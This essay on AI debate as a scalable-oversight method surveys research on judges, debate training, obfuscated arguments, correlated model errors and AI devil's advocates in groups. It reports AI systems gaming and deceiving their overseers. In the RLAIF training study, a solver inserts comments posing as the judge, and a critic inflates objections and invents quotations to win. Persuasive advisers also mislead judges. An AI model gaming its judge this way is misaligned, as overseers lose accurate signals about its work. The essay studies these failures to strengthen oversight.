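In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a less expert judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI, as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it has done one, but the same person may overlook a subtle flaw in a long answer. A second model could point out the flaw, the first could point out a flaw in that criticism, and so on, until the argument reaches something the person can judge.

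The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both so that they win more often.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer. The judge does not have to hear everything about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the point that matters most.

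The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Otherwise, training will reward whichever model is better at misleading the judge.

The claim clearly holds for counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes below one million. The judge cannot count them all, but can test a single number. Bob asks Alice for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false one and asks Alice to divide that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

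Irving and colleagues state the general idea as a formula. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after seeing the question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can win a short debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. A longer debate adds more statements and replies in the same pattern. A judge who works alone can settle only problems that are quick to solve, and a judge with one adviser can settle those whose answers are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in a much larger class called PSPACE. It includes problems that would take an enormous amount of time to solve directly but only a manageable amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and models do not argue perfectly.

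Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each picture. When two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, just as the advisers in Milgrom and Roberts's model can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate fails if the judge cannot trust what the debaters reveal.

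### Early tests with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of a large language model (LLM), both given the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. The copies could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text.

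For comparison, some judges had a single adviser, an arrangement known as "consultancy". The judge questioned a model that argued for one answer, and the researchers had the model argue for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help available to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate when they read debates, but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. The second result directly demonstrates capture, because the judge still made every decision but more of them went the way a mistaken adviser argued.

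The judges in this experiment could not see the story, so they had a great deal to gain from any adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But where the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues noted that the single adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time.

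They therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. This is closer to a leader's situation, since few advisers recommend something they think is wrong. Judges were just as convinced when the adviser chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When a second model had to oppose the choice, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

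### What a critic needs

By 2026 researchers were looking more closely at when a critic helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a programming problem or visual puzzle and a second copy of that model say whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Nobody assigned the critic a side, so in this respect it was more like a second opinion than a devil's advocate.

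One study tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts, mainly because judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges also checked the solutions themselves much less often once they had a critic's opinion to read, and tended to report the disagreement instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic that is no more accurate than the judge adds only another opinion and may lead the judge to do less checking.

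Letting the models rebut each other had no measurable effect in these experiments. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. These findings differ from the theory, in which replies expose lies, and from Krishna and Morgan's result that a longer debate between biased experts may reveal more. However, a critic that is free to agree is less likely to make false objections that need a reply.

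Some judges may do better if the models cooperate instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. But such a judge has little protection if the models agree on something false. This risk is why George considered it a malfunction when advisers settled their differences before seeing the president.

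### Human judges with opinions of their own

Leaders usually have an opinion before anyone advises them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser for people who held strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people and arranged each group so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

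Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Comparing these changes overstates the advantage of debate, because the people who read debates happened to start ten points lower. They finished about nine points ahead of the others and less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

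The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows four kinds of judge, with the models starting from their existing knowledge.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not quite statistically significant, but Gemma's was, and Gemma ended up doing no better than chance. The models already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. That makes it hard to conclude that people are better judges in general, but the results do suggest that a judge who already has good reason to be confident can do worse after listening to a skilful argument for the other side.

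Skilful arguments also persuade people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, with one model accusing the real culprit and another an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same evidence, but in most debates one side used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early framing that affects how people interpret the rest. The 369 participants could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit.

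The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, enough to raise the number of people who believed a debater from 50 in 100 to about 59. They worked for both true and false accusations. The experiment was too small to show which tricks mattered most. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But rewarding a model for winning debates has a similar selection effect, because training reinforces whatever convinces the judge.

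### Training models by debate

Irving and his colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments staged debates between models that had already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model scores another's answers, and the second is trained to earn higher scores. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well.

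A Google model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged them. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, even as the judge approved more and more of its answers. The solver had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as a critic. Well before the end of training, almost all its answers contained such comments.

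The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, and rewarded it whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, about two points higher than without the critic, and stayed close to that level instead of falling later. Training against the correct answers produced 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without it and training with the answers. The stability is more valuable than the higher peak, because most real questions have no answer key to show when to stop training.

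The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe, until it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. They consider manipulation of the judge the default result of debate training without restrictions on the players, but admit a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

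One version of the critic's prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it received no reward when the judge accepted a solution. By contrast, the Catholic Church's promoter of the faith could admit that he had no objection to a candidate for sainthood, and his salary did not depend on blocking candidates. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

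Other attempts have had mixed results. Wells and colleagues trained models to debate mathematics problems in a similar way. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training with fewer resources by generating many arguments and selecting the best. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding critics improved the results, but selecting the critics' best arguments improved them little further.

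All this work used problems with known answers, which a president deciding whether to send troops does not have. A judge who cannot settle a dispute by calculation may be easier to fool.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the prime number example, Bob could always tell which half of the range was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a case where he cannot. Alice may be able to break a false claim into many smaller claims so that only one is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know there is a flaw, but Bob cannot show it to the judge.

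Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. Bob has to challenge one step, but he cannot tell which is false, so he picks at random. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge checks a true step and concludes that Alice is right. Alice does not have to know which step is false either, so she can win with a false argument without telling a lie that anyone could catch. Debate depends on falsehoods being easier to refute than to defend, but here they are harder to refute.

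Under the proposed remedy, Bob estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to challenge his estimates. If Bob gives each step a 99 per cent chance, and the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100). A long argument made of plausible steps therefore no longer wins automatically. The researchers prove that a version of this procedure works when the players come close to playing as well as they can, but training does not always produce such players.

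Human advisers face a milder form of the same problem. A critic may be sure that a forecast is too optimistic but unable to say which of its dozens of assumptions is wrong. A decision-maker who insists that the critic identify a specific error will then accept the forecast.

### Whether several models are several advisers

A leader who distrusts one model might ask three. How much this helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

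Measuring the correlation takes some care, because two models that each get 95 per cent of questions right will usually agree, mainly because both are right. In 2025, Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity that corrects for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will match a third of the time.

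Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models come from the same developer or share the same underlying design. They also found a stronger correlation between more accurate models, so people who choose the most accurate models for a panel will also tend to choose ones that make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the correlations between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions: 0.82 between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The average was 0.771. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

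The correlation formula for two advisers shows what such a figure could mean. If each misses 30 per cent of flaws and r = 0.771, the probability that both miss a flaw is

0.3² + 0.771 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.252

The second adviser therefore catches only 16 per cent of the flaws that the first misses. With a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the human range, it would catch 56 per cent.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers measured errors in forecasts, whereas the formula concerns whether an adviser catches a flaw. Forecasting may also exaggerate the correlation, because when an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. The human figures come from other research, which may have used more predictable questions. The true correlation for flaws in a plan could therefore be well below 0.77, but advice from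 three companies' models still does not amount to three independent opinions.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from five small AI models. Each jury decided by majority vote whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 89.55 per cent at a third of the cost. The leading models shared most of their mistakes, so voting rarely corrected them. Two of the three members of the best jury were versions of the same model, Phi-4.

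Debate partly avoids this difficulty. If two copies of a model would give the same wrong answer, asking them separately does not expose the error, but requiring one copy to argue for a different answer may bring out evidence against the wrong one. In this respect, an assigned critic is more useful among AI models than among people who already disagree. Debate cannot supply facts that neither copy has, and it does not help if the right answer is missing from the options they must defend. For example, two copies arguing over a wall and insurance may never mention storage ponds.

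### Panels that talk themselves into agreement

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different arrangement, in which several models discuss a question as a committee would and then settle on an answer, usually by vote. Early experiments suggested that such discussion made models more accurate, but later work has been less favourable. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that discussion is no more accurate than separate answers when both use the same method of combining them. The early gains may therefore often have come from voting rather than discussion.

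Discussion can also remove the disagreement that makes a panel useful. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed models the answers of seven other models and varied how many of the seven were allies, which rejected a wrong answer that the rest gave. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models went along with the wrong answer. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

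| Allies among the seven | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Charlan Nemeth argued that a single dissenter can free other people to think for themselves. But a single ally did not help the small and medium models, which dropped the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to being a minority or already were one. The large models conformed much less and responded to the first ally, so better models may reduce this problem. However, only four large models were tested.

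A model that gives in to a majority may still hold the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports an experiment in which a unanimous majority led models to change their answers. Researchers who then examined the models' internal activity could still detect the premise on which a model had based its original answer, although no model had stated it. In both this experiment and Kennedy's poll of his advisers about the Bay of Pigs, the final answers suggested more agreement than there was.

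Carro and colleagues studied how minorities fare when they are right and when they are wrong. They gave AI judges a true or false belief in their instructions. The judges read a debate, gave an answer, and then discussed the debate in panels of three or seven. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, more than half of the minority judges changed their answer.

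Under this pressure, minority judges were more likely to give up a true belief than a false one. In those three-member panels without forced consensus, a minority judge with the true belief abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while one with the false belief switched to the true one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, and accuracy fell even in panels where most judges began with the true belief.

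Panels that mixed models from three developers did better. With seven members, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, and correct minorities now kept their answers more often than mistaken ones. Variety probably helped, but the mixed panels also contained different and sometimes better judges, and the researchers gave their members different personal backgrounds to act out, so the experiment cannot fully separate these causes. Adding members did not significantly improve the final accuracy of either kind of panel, as the correlation formula would predict for advisers who make much the same errors.

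Discussion did not make the human judges in the same study more accurate either. After reading debates, groups of people were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the researchers counted votes equally, and 65.3 per cent when they weighted the votes by confidence. Accuracy was about 62 per cent after the debates and stayed there after people talked to each other. A leader with several AI advisers should therefore record each one's answer before any of them sees the others'.

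### An AI devil's advocate in a human group

An AI model can also play devil's advocate in a meeting, which spares any member from having to do it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024) with 120 groups of two or three people, who had to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also received a prediction from a separate AI tool, which the researchers had trained without data on Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes so that it would do badly on them. The tool was right in 66 per cent of test cases overall but only 48 per cent of cases involving such defendants.

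A language model, GPT-3.5, criticised either the tool's prediction or the group's initial majority opinion. In some groups it posted three objections at the beginning, and in others it joined the discussion and answered people's arguments. The remaining groups had no devil's advocate.

Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that joined in and criticised the tool made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.047), and with this many versions tested on several measures, one such result could be due to chance. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants in the tool's training data, so the advocate did little for the people the tool was most likely to be wrong about. Criticising the group's majority opinion, which is what a human devil's advocate usually does, had no clear effect.

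In the same experiment, groups that saw three opening objections to the tool's prediction followed its correct predictions slightly more often than groups without an advocate, though this difference could also be due to chance. Weak objections may have made a sound prediction look stronger. That would help when the prediction is right, but Nemeth found that people facing an assigned critic may produce more arguments for what they already think, whether or not it is true.

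Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Managers in the 1980s experiments reacted similarly to structured conflict. A leader who judged an AI critic by asking people whether the meeting had gone well might switch off the version that worked best.

A more recent design gives the AI a role closer to that of George's custodian. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model that helps a group choose a job applicant. The model must identify the current favourite, pick a rival and argue for the rival in no more than 75 words, using facts about the applicants that a particular member holds. It may not invent facts or say which qualities matter most. The design is meant to address the main weakness of groups in the hidden-profile experiments.

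An AI critic might also make it easier for a junior person to disagree. In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the group might as well save the effort if it was going to reach the same decision anyway.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in South Korea with 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it.

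In half the groups, an AI model posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. Juniors in those groups were more satisfied with the decision, by more than one point on a seven-point scale, and felt less marginalised. They did not feel safer about disagreeing or write more.

In the other half, a junior could also send the AI a private message, which it would reword and post as its own opinion, so the seniors could not tell which posts came from the junior. Lee and colleagues expected this anonymity to make juniors feel safer, but their average safety rating fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.17 with it. Juniors also felt more marginalised. They typed more but sent no more messages, and the increase in typing was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

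The interviews suggest why. Juniors saw the group dismiss their opinions when those opinions appeared under the AI's name. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." President Johnson had made George Ball's dissent easier to discount by calling it an assignment, and presenting the juniors' sincere disagreement as the AI's had a similar effect. It also kept them from defending their opinions openly.

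Only 12 juniors used each version, and they were playing roles for an hour or two, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. People may also pay more attention to AI advice as models improve. But across all groups, about 80 per cent of decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The counterarguments made juniors happier with the outcome without giving them much more power over it. A leader could mistake that satisfaction for evidence that the group had considered the juniors' objections.
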